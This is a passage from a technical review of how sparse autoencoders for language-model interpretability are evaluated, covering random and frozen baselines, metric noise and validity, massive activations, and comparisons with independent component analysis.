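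The conclusion about the tests is largely right, but "match" is too strong because the figures come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines comes close on every test. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK on layer 12, with about 160 active latents.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
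| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The strictly frozen versions were far behind on explained variance and clearly behind on RAVEL. They were closest on single-latent probing, which is a weak test. On the same layer, Karvonen and colleagues got 0.65 by probing the model's raw coordinates without an autoencoder. When the probe used five latents, the gap to the best baseline grew to 0.05.

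Across models, layers and baselines, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each version had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that there is no difference.

The near-tie on RAVEL for Llama-3-8B looks even more favourable to the baselines, but it is weak evidence about features because the test could hardly detect whether there was a working autoencoder on this layer. A fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.533 and the soft-frozen version 0.519, while an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, since it fails completely on the target fact and preserves all the others. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama had collapsed, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, and it still scored 0.485,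 compared with 0.527 for the fully trained JumpReLU autoencoder. The test has the same problem on layer 19 of Gemma, where full training scored about 0.51.

### Does a nearly frozen dictionary still learn?

The soft-frozen decoder has the most striking scores, but calling it random is misleading. Keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction still lets an atom turn 37 degrees. Training can move the atom to 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, which is enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature. The best of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.09.

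Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of these atoms can reach a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. So no atom can point exactly along the feature, but an atom can still carry a good deal of information about it.

Their own results with tighter limits suggest that the small permitted movement matters a lot. The first row below is the frozen decoder with starting directions drawn in the same way as for the soft-frozen versions. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table did better because its random directions followed the covariance of the activations.)

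| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest turn | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0.430 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| No limit | any | 0.852 | 0.720 |

Letting the atoms turn by just 18 degrees closed about 60% of the gap in explained variance and 75% of the gap in RAVEL, so the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a constrained learner than as a null baseline. But its RAVEL score still weakens the case for treating high scores as evidence of real features. An atom with a similarity of 0.95 to a random direction is not a feature's direction, yet a dictionary made entirely of such atoms does nearly as well on RAVEL as an unrestricted one.

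In both versions that restrict the decoder, the encoder is still trained without restriction. Interpretability and probing depend only on the encoder, so a frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for them. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90, so training evidently makes latents easier to interpret.

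Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because, after 5% of training, a JumpReLU autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance while most of its atoms were still close to their random starts. By the end of training, it explained 86%. They hypothesize that autoencoders may be in a lazy training regime, in which a network reduces its loss through small changes to many weights without learning substantially new directions.

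The evidence for this is fairly weak because the measurements of the atoms stop at 10% of training. Atoms can keep moving long after reconstruction levels off, as they did in Liu's experiment on modular arithmetic. Measuring how far the atoms have moved by the end of training would be a more direct test.

### Features in random networks

Another null baseline randomises the language model instead of the autoencoder. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders produce apparent features even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar with a random GPT-2, whose latents could also get good descriptions.

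A transformer with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder trained on it can learn a latent that fires on a single word, such as *Tuesday*, and that description is easy to test. The latent may be easy to interpret, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model learned. A claim that a model has learned a concept therefore needs a comparison with a random network, and the concept should be one that isn't visible in individual words.

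### How large must a difference be?

Even a fair baseline is of little use if the test is too noisy. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, changing only the test's random seed. Chanin then used the standard deviation s of the five scores to calculate the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level, about 3.93 × s. The table compares these thresholds with the gaps between the scores of Korznikov and colleagues' trained BatchTopK autoencoder and its best baseline.

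| Test | Trained minus best baseline | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.03 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.03 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | −0.01 | 0.004 |

By these thresholds, the single-latent probing gap could be noise and the other three gaps are real. But the thresholds come from a single autoencoder, and another can give a different result. On the version with 16,384 latents, the standard deviation for single-latent probing was 0.004 instead of 0.009, which would lower the threshold to about 0.016 and make the same gap count as reliable.

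The interpretability threshold is probably too low for this comparison. It applies to a sample of 1,000 latents, but Korznikov and colleagues used 200 and ran the test once. With a fifth as many latents, the noise should be about √5 times as large, which would raise the threshold to roughly 0.036, just above the gap.

The RAVEL threshold reflects only the noise in testing one fixed autoencoder, and training adds more. Korznikov and colleagues' RAVEL scores had standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.05 across seeds, so a difference of 0.01 is well within the noise. The threshold also looks unusually small because the RAVEL score averages two parts that tend to offset each other. Success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001.

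### Do better autoencoders score higher?

A test can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this in two ways.

The first was to follow four autoencoders through 1.5 billion tokens of training. TPP fell during training for all four when the test removed 50 or more latents, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders when it removed ten. Chanin treats this as a clear failure of the metrics, since an autoencoder shouldn't get worse with training. That assumption may not hold, because the training loss can reward absorption. An autoencoder could therefore become worse at isolating concepts as its loss improves, and a good test should detect that.

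The second check is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this assumption. Chanin built versions of probing, TPP and SCR for the synthetic data in SynthSAEBench and applied them to 35 trained autoencoders. The scores' rank correlation with the MCC, which measures how well the atoms match the true features, should be clearly positive.

| Test | Setting | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
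| Sparse probing for one feature | 1 latent | 0.70 |
| | 16 latents | 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| | 500 latents removed | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 latents removed | 0.65 |
| | 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

With ten latents removed, SCR ranked a perfect autoencoder, with the true features and exact codes, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even though SCR looks acceptable at this setting. TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to atom quality. With more latents removed, TPP correlated positively with atom quality, but the correlation was even higher for features so rare that the autoencoder wouldn't be expected to represent them. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests.

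This weakens some comparisons that relied on TPP and SCR. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight SAEBench tests despite worse reconstruction, but two of those five were TPP and SCR. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder did poorly at removing an unwanted correlation, but that result also came from a test of the SCR kind, so it deserves less weight than their results on agreement between runs.

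Sparse probing did best overall, particularly the newer version with 113 datasets instead of five. That version had very little noise and separated different architectures more clearly than any other test except reconstruction. The evidence that it tracks true features is indirect, though, because its datasets are text and Chanin could check only a synthetic version of probing. Autoencoders with high probing scores can also differ widely in how well they recover the true features. With 16 latents, accuracy on the synthetic data was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, while the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

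The tests were poor tools for choosing between similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL and two settings of the 113-dataset probing test. On several of the remaining scores, a different variant did best with each seed.

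Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so the synthetic data couldn't show whether either one tracks the true features.

### Testing latents against changes in the input

One weakness of probing is that a latent can predict a concept without representing it. For example, a latent for water would help a classifier detect ducks. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing one concept and holding everything else fixed.

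The experiments used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and photographs of birds that people had labelled with attributes such as "spotted breast". For each label, the method picks the best latent, then adds up to two more that fire on labelled images the earlier ones missed. This lets it handle a concept that the autoencoder has split across several latents. An image generator then edits each photograph to change one attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. The latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off.

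The score for this response fell to nearly zero for untrained autoencoders and for random activations. A common score for whether each latent responds to similar images barely changed under the same controls. As TopK dictionaries grew from 128 to 2,048 latents, their latents matched the bird labels better but responded to the edits much less reliably. With more latents to choose from, it is easier to find one that fits the labels by chance.

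This is good evidence about when a latent fires, at least for labelled concepts. But the test never uses the atoms, so shuffling them would not change the score. The test is also harder to apply to language, where changing one concept in a sentence often changes others.

### Averages can hide the most active latents

Most scores average over a random sample of latents, so a latent that dominates many activations counts as much as one that rarely fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 autoencoders and found that the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some autoencoders. A random sample of 200 latents from a dictionary of 65,536 would include at least one of those ten about 3% of the time.

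Zhang and Wang argue that latents should serve as basic units of explanation, which they call atomic interpretable units. Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one. From this they derive five requirements: no duplicate latents, no missing concepts, no mixed latents, no dead latents, and few active latents per input.

Their main new test checks for mixed latents. It ranks latents by their average share of the total activation and samples from each quarter of the ranking. A language model receives a latent's description and three passages, which activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly, and has to order them by activation strength. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Unlike a yes-or-no test, this can detect a description that is right about whether a latent fires but wrong about how strongly. In a control with 80 synthetic latents, the ordering test gave a correct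 description a higher score than one that swapped the moderate and strong cases for all 80, whereas yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

On real autoencoders, the model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This difference is small but statistically clear, and it didn't appear in JumpReLU autoencoders. It shows that dominant latents aren't reliably cleaner than others, but not that they are uninterpretable.

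The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates (atoms with a similarity above 0.7), 1.64 times as many as the average active latent in the typical autoencoder. Some of these pairs seem to divide one direction between different contexts. In an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and they were rarely active together. Their atoms had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either to the model's activations raised the probability of the same next word by a similar amount. Describing the first latent by when it fires would make it seem much more specific to "the" than its effect on the model is.

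### When one direction dominates

A large share of the activation can also come from a few enormous values that don't represent a concept. In many language models, these massive activations appear in a few coordinates at certain positions, often at the first token. They can put nearly all the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this distorts both explained variance and the usual way of finding important latents.

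Let w be the share of the variance along the dominant direction. The total unexplained share is then

w × (unexplained share along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is multiplied by 1 − w, so even a large error can have little effect on the score. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where w was about 99.9%, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

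The second distortion concerns importance, which researchers often measure by removing a latent and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. On GPT-2, the latents ranked most important by this measure were less reproducible than others, the opposite of what one would expect. About 47 of the top 50 had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

Suppose, for example, that the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One atom along that direction can reconstruct the activation exactly, but so can the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a coefficient of 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. Under TopK, both solutions score equally well if enough latents can be active. Many other pairs also work, so different runs find different pairs. Removing (0.8, 0.6) leaves (5, −3.75). The −3.75 is an error in a direction where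 the activation was zero, and it can do a lot of damage even though neither atom represents a concept.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside the dominant direction. On four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution. An L1 penalty should also help, since the pair's coefficients sum to 12.5 and the single atom's coefficient is only 10. Adding a small penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that reappeared in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. This may partly explain why L1 autoencoders often agree more across runs.

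The main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents then reappeared, compared with 4% to 39.5% before. For an existing autoencoder, leaving out latents whose atoms have a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with the dominant direction worked nearly as well. Neither method makes the whole dictionary stable. Even after subtracting the direction, only 44% to 68% of all latents reappeared.

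The problem is much smaller in some cases. Most of the top latents on the two Gemma 2 models were reproducible from the start, so the problem doesn't undermine the audit of Gemma Scope. When Delisle and Tan excluded the dominant direction for released autoencoders, the unexplained share barely changed for Gemma Scope, roughly doubled for Gemma Scope 2 and rose about a hundredfold for Qwen Scope. Excluding extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers did in training, removed nearly all of the difference for Qwen Scope.

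### Checks for a claimed discovery

Someone who reports that a latent represents a real feature of a language model should be able to show the following:

1. The latent beats suitable baselines. For a claim about when it fires, these should include a frozen encoder and fully random weights with the same L0. For a claim about its direction, they should include shuffled and frozen atoms.
2. The advantage is larger than the variation between training runs, not just larger than the noise in repeating the test.
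3. A similar latent appears in runs with different random starting weights.
4. The description predicts weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones, and the latent responds when the concept changes and as little else as possible does.
5. Changing the latent affects the model as the description predicts, and changing a random direction by the same amount doesn't.
6. The atom isn't helping to reconstruct a dominant direction, and no near-duplicate atom has the same effect in other contexts.
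7. If the claim is that the model learned the concept, the same procedure doesn't find it in a model with random weights.

Scores for the whole dictionary can't replace these checks, because a dictionary with a good average score can still contain bad latents. Even a latent that passes all seven checks could have the wrong direction, like the "jazz" atom that has absorbed part of "music". To detect this, we also need to test whether the "music" latent still fires on jazz.

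## How does independent component analysis compare with a sparse autoencoder?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older method for separating mixed signals. In the standard example, several microphones at a party each record every voice in the room, and ICA recovers the individual voices from the recordings. For a language model, the recordings are the coordinates of the activation and the voices are the features. ICA assumes that the features vary independently of each other and looks for directions along which the data are as unlike a bell curve as possible. Because it doesn't look for sparse codes, it has no sparsity setting, but standard ICA can return at most d directions.

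### Why rare features stand out

The usual measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis. To compute it, one subtracts the average from the data, takes the average fourth power, divides by the squared variance, and subtracts 3. It is zero for a bell curve and large for a quantity that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. For a feature that is on with probability p and always has the same strength when on, it is

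1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

A binary feature that is active 1% of the time has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A direction that mixes N such independent features equally has 1/N of that excess kurtosis, or about 47.5 for two features and 0.95 for 100. A typical direction in activation space mixes many features and looks almost Gaussian, while a direction that isolates one rare feature is strongly non-Gaussian.

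Kurtosis works less well for common features. It is zero for a feature that is on 21% of the time and −2 for one that is on half the time. The first feature is not Gaussian, so another measure of non-Gaussianity could detect it, but a search for high kurtosis will favour rare features.

### From activations to components

FastICA, which Hyvärinen published in 1999, is the most widely used algorithm. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

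1. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation.
2. Whiten the data. This means rotating them onto their principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variance) and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The resulting vectors z have a variance of one in every direction, and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
3. Choose random perpendicular directions of length one.
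4. Replace each direction w with the average of z(w · z)³ over the data, minus 3w.
5. Make the directions perpendicular again and reset their lengths to one.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the directions stop moving.

If the features are independent and there are no more of them than dimensions, whitening makes them perpendicular, so only a rotation remains to be found. Step 4 finds it very quickly. Suppose there are two features with the same kurtosis, and w is 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. The update cubes both coefficients, up to a common factor, which gives 0.92 and 0.39 after rescaling. The next two updates give 0.997 and 0.075, then 1.000 and 0.0004.

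Each component has two directions in the original space. One is used to compute the component's score from an activation, like a row of an autoencoder's encoder, and the other is what the component contributes to the reconstruction, like an atom. With d components, every activation is reconstructed exactly, but nearly all the scores are non-zero.

### The classical guarantee

Suppose that each data point is an exact linear mixture of independent sources, with as many sources as dimensions and an invertible mixing matrix. ICA can then determine the mixing matrix from the data, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Comon proved this in 1994, and *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) restates it. The result extends to fewer sources than dimensions. Two Gaussian sources can't be separated because,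 once they are scaled to equal variance, any rotation of the pair gives two independent Gaussians again.

This theorem doesn't require sparsity. Features could be on half the time, and any number could be on at once. But it does assume that the features are independent and that there is no superposition.

The three features 120 degrees apart in the plane show why ICA fails under superposition. Suppose they are independent and each is on 1% of the time. Whitening can't make three directions perpendicular in two dimensions, and here it leaves the angles between them unchanged. The excess kurtosis is 47.5 in every direction, so kurtosis can't identify the true features. Even with a better measure, ICA would return two perpendicular directions, and it could recover at most one of the features because no two of them are perpendicular.

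In a larger space, individual features can still be distinguished from random directions. With 7,680 random features in 768 dimensions, each independently on 1% of the time, the excess kurtosis is about 0.8 along a true feature and 0.04 along a random direction. But ICA can return at most 768 of these features, and it may not recover even those exactly because it requires whitened components to be perpendicular.

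Independence can also fail without superposition. Suppose that "music" is on for 2% of inputs and "jazz" is on for half of those. Their correlation is 0.70, and ICA's components are uncorrelated by construction, so it can't return both. But "music without jazz" and "jazz" are each on for 1% of inputs and are almost independent. ICA will therefore return components very close to these two, with one atom along music and the other along music plus jazz. An L1 penalty favours this same absorbed dictionary, so replacing an autoencoder with ICA doesn't avoid absorption.

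### More features than dimensions

In theory, independence can be enough to identify features even under superposition. Wang and Seigal cite an earlier result that, for any number of sources, the data determine the mixing matrix if no source is Gaussian and no two columns of the matrix are parallel. In the example with three features, the average sixth power depends on direction, so it contains the information that kurtosis lacks.

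Wang and Seigal settled the remaining case, in which one source is Gaussian. For almost all choices of directions, the whole matrix is identifiable if there are at most d(d − 1)/2 sources, or 294,528 in 768 dimensions. Far above this limit, the data still determine every direction except the Gaussian source's. Gaussian noise is therefore a smaller problem than dependence between features. Knowing the directions doesn't give the codes, so one still needs something like sparsity to choose between possible codes.

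Finding the directions is also harder, because the whitening trick no longer works. In *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) instead reweight the data in many ways and compute a covariance matrix each time. If the sources are independent, each matrix is a weighted sum of the same building blocks, one for each feature. They then use convex optimisation to search for a single block.

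They proved that this finds a feature with high probability if the features are random and there are fewer than about 2d log d of them. That is about 10,200 features in 768 dimensions, or 13 per dimension. They conjecture that the true limit is d²/4, or about 147,000. Their experiments used synthetic data and small images. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, reaching the proven limit would take more than 35,000 covariance matrices with 5.3 million entries each, so it isn't clear that the method would use fewer computing resources than an autoencoder.

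Podosinnikova and colleagues note that fitting ICA by maximum likelihood is the same as sparse coding with an L1 penalty if the sources are assumed to follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. An L1 autoencoder is therefore closely related to ICA with more components than dimensions. In practice, the main difference is that a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary, while ICA learns a compact one with much less training.

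### Getting ICA to converge on language models

*ICA Lens* by Liu and Han (2026) is the most thorough test of the compact version. They fitted ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million activations per layer from randomly chosen positions in web text, code and other documents. They also fitted it to the models' token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model takes context into account. Each Gemma Scope autoencoder was trained on at least 4,000 times as many activations.

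Their FastICA uses the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine instead of the fourth power, which reduces the influence of extreme values. It still failed to converge on most layers of GPT-2, so they made three changes.

The first is row normalisation, which divides each activation by its length before centring. Variation in length alone can make data look non-Gaussian. Suppose the activations are Gaussian, except that 1% of them are multiplied by ten. Every direction then has an excess kurtosis of about 74, even though there are no features to find. Normalisation removes this effect, but it also discards the length and makes each feature's strength depend on what else is active, so the data fit the theorem's assumptions less exactly.

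The second change is to the stopping rule. FastICA normally accepts a fit only when every component has stopped moving. If a fit fails this test, Liu and Han still accept it when at least 95% of the components have stopped, and they mark the rest as unstable. The table shows how these two changes affected the results for the 12 layers of GPT-2.

| Activations | Components that must settle | Layers accepted | Total iterations |
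|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | All | 2 | 3,492 |
| Normalised | All | 8 | 3,107 |
| Raw | 95% | 6 | 2,954 |
| Normalised | 95% | 10 | 2,741 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement. The other two layers passed because the rule was looser, not because the fit improved.

The third change applies to a layer that still fails. It is refitted with half as many components, and the number is halved again until the layer passes or has only 16 left. This halving seems to have been common on Gemma. Liu and Han later sampled 47 components from its layers, not counting the embeddings, and every one had an index below 900. If most of these layers had kept all 2,304 components, many of the indices would have been higher.

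Convergence is also weak evidence that the components are correct. Nine GPT-2 layers met the strict rule with only 1,000 normalised activations, one more than with a million, even though 1,000 points are far too few to estimate components reliably in 768 dimensions. With so few points, ICA could get an excess kurtosis of nearly 600 by aligning a component with a single activation. The stopping rule follows only one fit, so a better check would be to refit from a different random rotation, or on different text, and see whether the same components return.

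### What the components respond to

ICA's components were much more non-Gaussian than random directions, which stayed close to Gaussian in all three models. Autoencoder atoms fell in between. ICA's lead over the autoencoders is expected because it optimises non-Gaussianity. The autoencoders' atoms were clearly non-Gaussian even though they weren't trained to be, which supports the idea that the two methods respond to some of the same structure.

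Liu and Han also measured how much context each component needs. They took passages that strongly activate a component, cut them down to the last few tokens, and found the shortest piece that still gave the component one of the 15 largest scores with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. In GPT-2, a component for the word "after" needed only that token and had an excess kurtosis of 298, the value an on-off feature would have if it were active on 0.33% of inputs. A component for video-game discussions needed about three tokens and had an excess kurtosis of 31.

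This suggests that ICA's objective favours detectors for particular words and phrases. A component for a topic that spans whole paragraphs may be active on too many tokens to have high kurtosis. ICA still finds some broader components, and those that need the most context were often most common in middle layers.

Experts labelled 50 randomly chosen components from each model to test whether people could interpret them. They labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low confidence, while the other 8 remained unclear. The most common components responded to a single word or group of words (54), followed by those that responded to short phrases (33). Others responded to Turkish text, accusations of bad behaviour, or a reference back to one of two alternatives, for example.

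The experts tested their labels with pairs of prompts, where only one prompt in each pair should activate the component. For the "after" component, the sentence "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" gave a score of −22.4 at "after". Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary, so a large negative score is as meaningful as a large positive one. A second expert then wrote similar prompts for each of the 127 high-confidence labels and found 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported.

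These results are better evidence than a list of top examples, because the prompts could have shown the labels to be wrong. But the second expert checked only labels that the first experts were already sure of. In the whole sample, 121 of 150 components (81%) had supported labels, and the sample included only components that had converged. The second expert could also see the first label, which makes agreement more likely.

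The audit's main weakness is that it didn't put autoencoder latents or random directions through the same process. It shows that people can interpret most of the components, but not that the components are easier to interpret than the alternatives. It also doesn't show that the model learned them, since "after" is the kind of word-level pattern that would also appear in a network with random weights.

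### Scores against autoencoders

Liu and Han compared ICA with publicly released autoencoders on two SAEBench tests, using two layers from each model. ICA scores can be negative, so Liu and Han split each component into two non-negative latents, one for each sign. A full ICA fit of GPT-2 therefore gives 1,536 latents.

The first test was sparse probing, which trains a classifier on the few latents that best separate a labelled concept. Liu and Han present the results as curves, with no table of scores. ICA was close to the public autoencoders on all three models. It consistently beat principal component analysis and ITDA, which builds its dictionary from stored activations. On layer 12 of Gemma, it also beat the smaller dictionaries nested inside a Matryoshka autoencoder. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe ICA's performance as comparable to that of autoencoders, which is fair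 for this test.

The second test was targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which switches off the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier becomes less accurate. ICA scored higher than the autoencoders when the test switched off a small or medium number of latents. When it switched off many, the autoencoders matched ICA and sometimes scored higher.

The probing result is the stronger of the two, partly because ICA had a smaller dictionary. Even at full size, it had only 4,608 latents on Gemma, compared with 16,384 for the autoencoder on layer 12. The test picks the best latents from the whole dictionary, so a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good one by chance. However, ICA's dense scores include weak responses that an autoencoder would set to zero, and these may help a classifier when the test averages over a whole text. Probing also tests only ICA's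 reading directions, not its atoms.

The TPP result deserves little weight because the test did badly in Chanin's audit, as Liu and Han acknowledge. At the usual setting of ten latents removed, autoencoders whose latents fired more accurately on synthetic data tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.69). TPP is also noisy. With 50 latents removed, one Gemma Scope autoencoder had an average score of 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. ICA did best at these small numbers of removed latents.

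ICA's lead on TPP may have a simpler explanation. ICA divides the activation into at most d components, so each one tends to carry a larger share of it than one of the autoencoder's 16,384 latents does. An autoencoder may also split a concept such as "nurse" into several latents, and the test would have to remove all of them. Removing the same number of ICA components and autoencoder latents therefore isn't the same intervention.

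The autoencoders also differed from ICA in size, training data and normalisation. The Matryoshka comparison helps address the difference in size, but not the other two. A fairer test would train an autoencoder with the same number of latents on the same million normalised activations, though this might favour ICA, because autoencoders would probably do worse with so little data. Another useful test would compare reconstruction with both methods limited to, say, 40 latents per input. Without that limit, ICA with d components reconstructs perfectly, but so does any other set of d linearly independent directions.

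The most important missing comparison is with a random rotation of the whitened data. This would have the same number of components as ICA, the same split into positive and negative latents and the same reconstruction, and would differ only in that its directions were not chosen to be non-Gaussian. Liu and Han used random directions as a baseline for kurtosis but not for probing, TPP or labelling.

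Principal component analysis partly fills this gap for probing, because its components are one particular rotation of the whitened data. ICA outperforms it, which shows that the choice of rotation matters. But principal components are an unusual rotation and might do worse than a random one. For TPP, Liu and Han compared ICA only with autoencoders, so even this partial baseline is missing.

### How similar are the directions?

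For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the most similar atom in a public autoencoder for the same layer. Most components had a moderate match. They print the lowest, median and highest similarities among their audited components:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

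The median similarity of 0.44 is well above chance, since a random direction in GPT-2 would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of 30,000 random atoms. But 0.44 still corresponds to an angle of 64 degrees. None of the audited Qwen components reached 0.7, the threshold Paulo and Belrose used to decide whether two autoencoders shared a latent. By this measure, ICA and autoencoders mostly find different directions.

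Some pairs of ICA components and SAE latents still behaved similarly. For the three components with a median match, the matching latent was active on the passage that activated the component most strongly, but for the three with the lowest match, the latent was inactive on that passage.

Comparing the two methods also cast doubt on some autoencoder labels. One Gemma latent had a public label about encouragement, but its nearest ICA component seemed to respond to stories about women. The latent's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's hobbies, 77 on the same sentence with a man instead, and 41 on a sentence about a man who likes cars and football. This suggests that gender affects the latent, although the topic evidently matters too.

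Moderate overlap doesn't show which method's directions are closer to the true features. If there is superposition, ICA's directions must be partly wrong, because ICA can't represent more than d features. Sparse autoencoders can represent more, but their loss can also favour wrong directions. Testing both methods on synthetic activations with known features would be more informative than comparing them with each other.

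### Why earlier tests favoured autoencoders

ICA did worse than a sparse autoencoder in one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders for language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared automated interpretability scores for 150 latents from each method on Pythia-70M. The autoencoder scored much higher than ICA in early layers, but about the same in layer 4 and only slightly higher in the final layer. ICA scored higher than the other alternatives, which were principal components, random directions and the model's own coordinates.

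The autoencoder's latents fire rarely while ICA components are always active, but this difference explains only a small part of the autoencoder's lead. When Cunningham and colleagues allowed only a fixed number of ICA components to be active on each input, most of the gap remained. The autoencoder's larger number of latents doesn't explain the lead either, since autoencoders with fewer latents than dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones.

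The quality of the ICA fit is a more plausible explanation. Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to about 4 million activations with standard software that ran only on CPUs. In the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, the forum post announcing the paper, one of them said that ICA was fitted to 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders and that someone might be able to improve on it. Liu and Han argue that such software often fails to converge on language models, and their GPT-2 results support this. But they didn't rerun the original comparison on Pythia, and more data may not help much if the main limit is the number of components.

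A later comparison also favoured autoencoders. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods isolate facts, such as the official language of a region, in Gemma 2. They switched off the most active latents for each fact and measured the relative drop in the probability of the right answer. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the drop was about 0.78 for autoencoders, roughly 1.3 times that for ICA. The autoencoders' interpretability score was about 0.64, twice ICA's.

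The first of these results may overstate the difference. Chen, Cao and colleagues replaced the whole activation with a reconstruction from the remaining latents. An autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect even with every latent on, so some of the drop could come from reconstruction error. A full set of ICA components reconstructs the activation exactly. The number of latents removed also varied, because the method switched off every latent whose activation exceeded 30% of the largest.

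The ICA baseline is also unclear. The listed settings give it four times as many components as dimensions, which standard FastICA can't produce. They also specify a cubic update, like the one in step 4 above, which is more sensitive to extreme activations than Liu and Han's version. If a few enormous activations dominated the fit, ICA would have done badly because of them, and row normalisation might fix that.

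The earlier papers and Liu and Han ran different tests, so their results don't contradict each other. The earlier papers found that autoencoder latents were easier for a language model to describe than ICA components. Liu and Han found that ICA was about as good as an autoencoder for probing and that people could label most of its components, but they didn't compare the two methods on readability. The fairest way to compare readability would be to run automated interpretability on Liu and Han's improved ICA fits, matched autoencoders and a random rotation of the same data.

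## How do matrix factorisation and other simple methods compare?

ICA is simpler to fit than a sparse autoencoder but limits the number of features. Some other simple methods need almost no computation but assume a lot about the features, while others fit the same kind of large dictionary as a sparse autoencoder without using gradient descent.

### Raw neurons

The simplest option is to use the network's own neurons, which need no fitting. Most of a transformer's neurons are in its MLP layers, which add their results to the residual stream, the running total that later layers read. Because the neurons are fixed, the user has nothing to choose, and repeating the analysis can't produce a different set. The question is whether an autoencoder finds anything the neurons don't already show.

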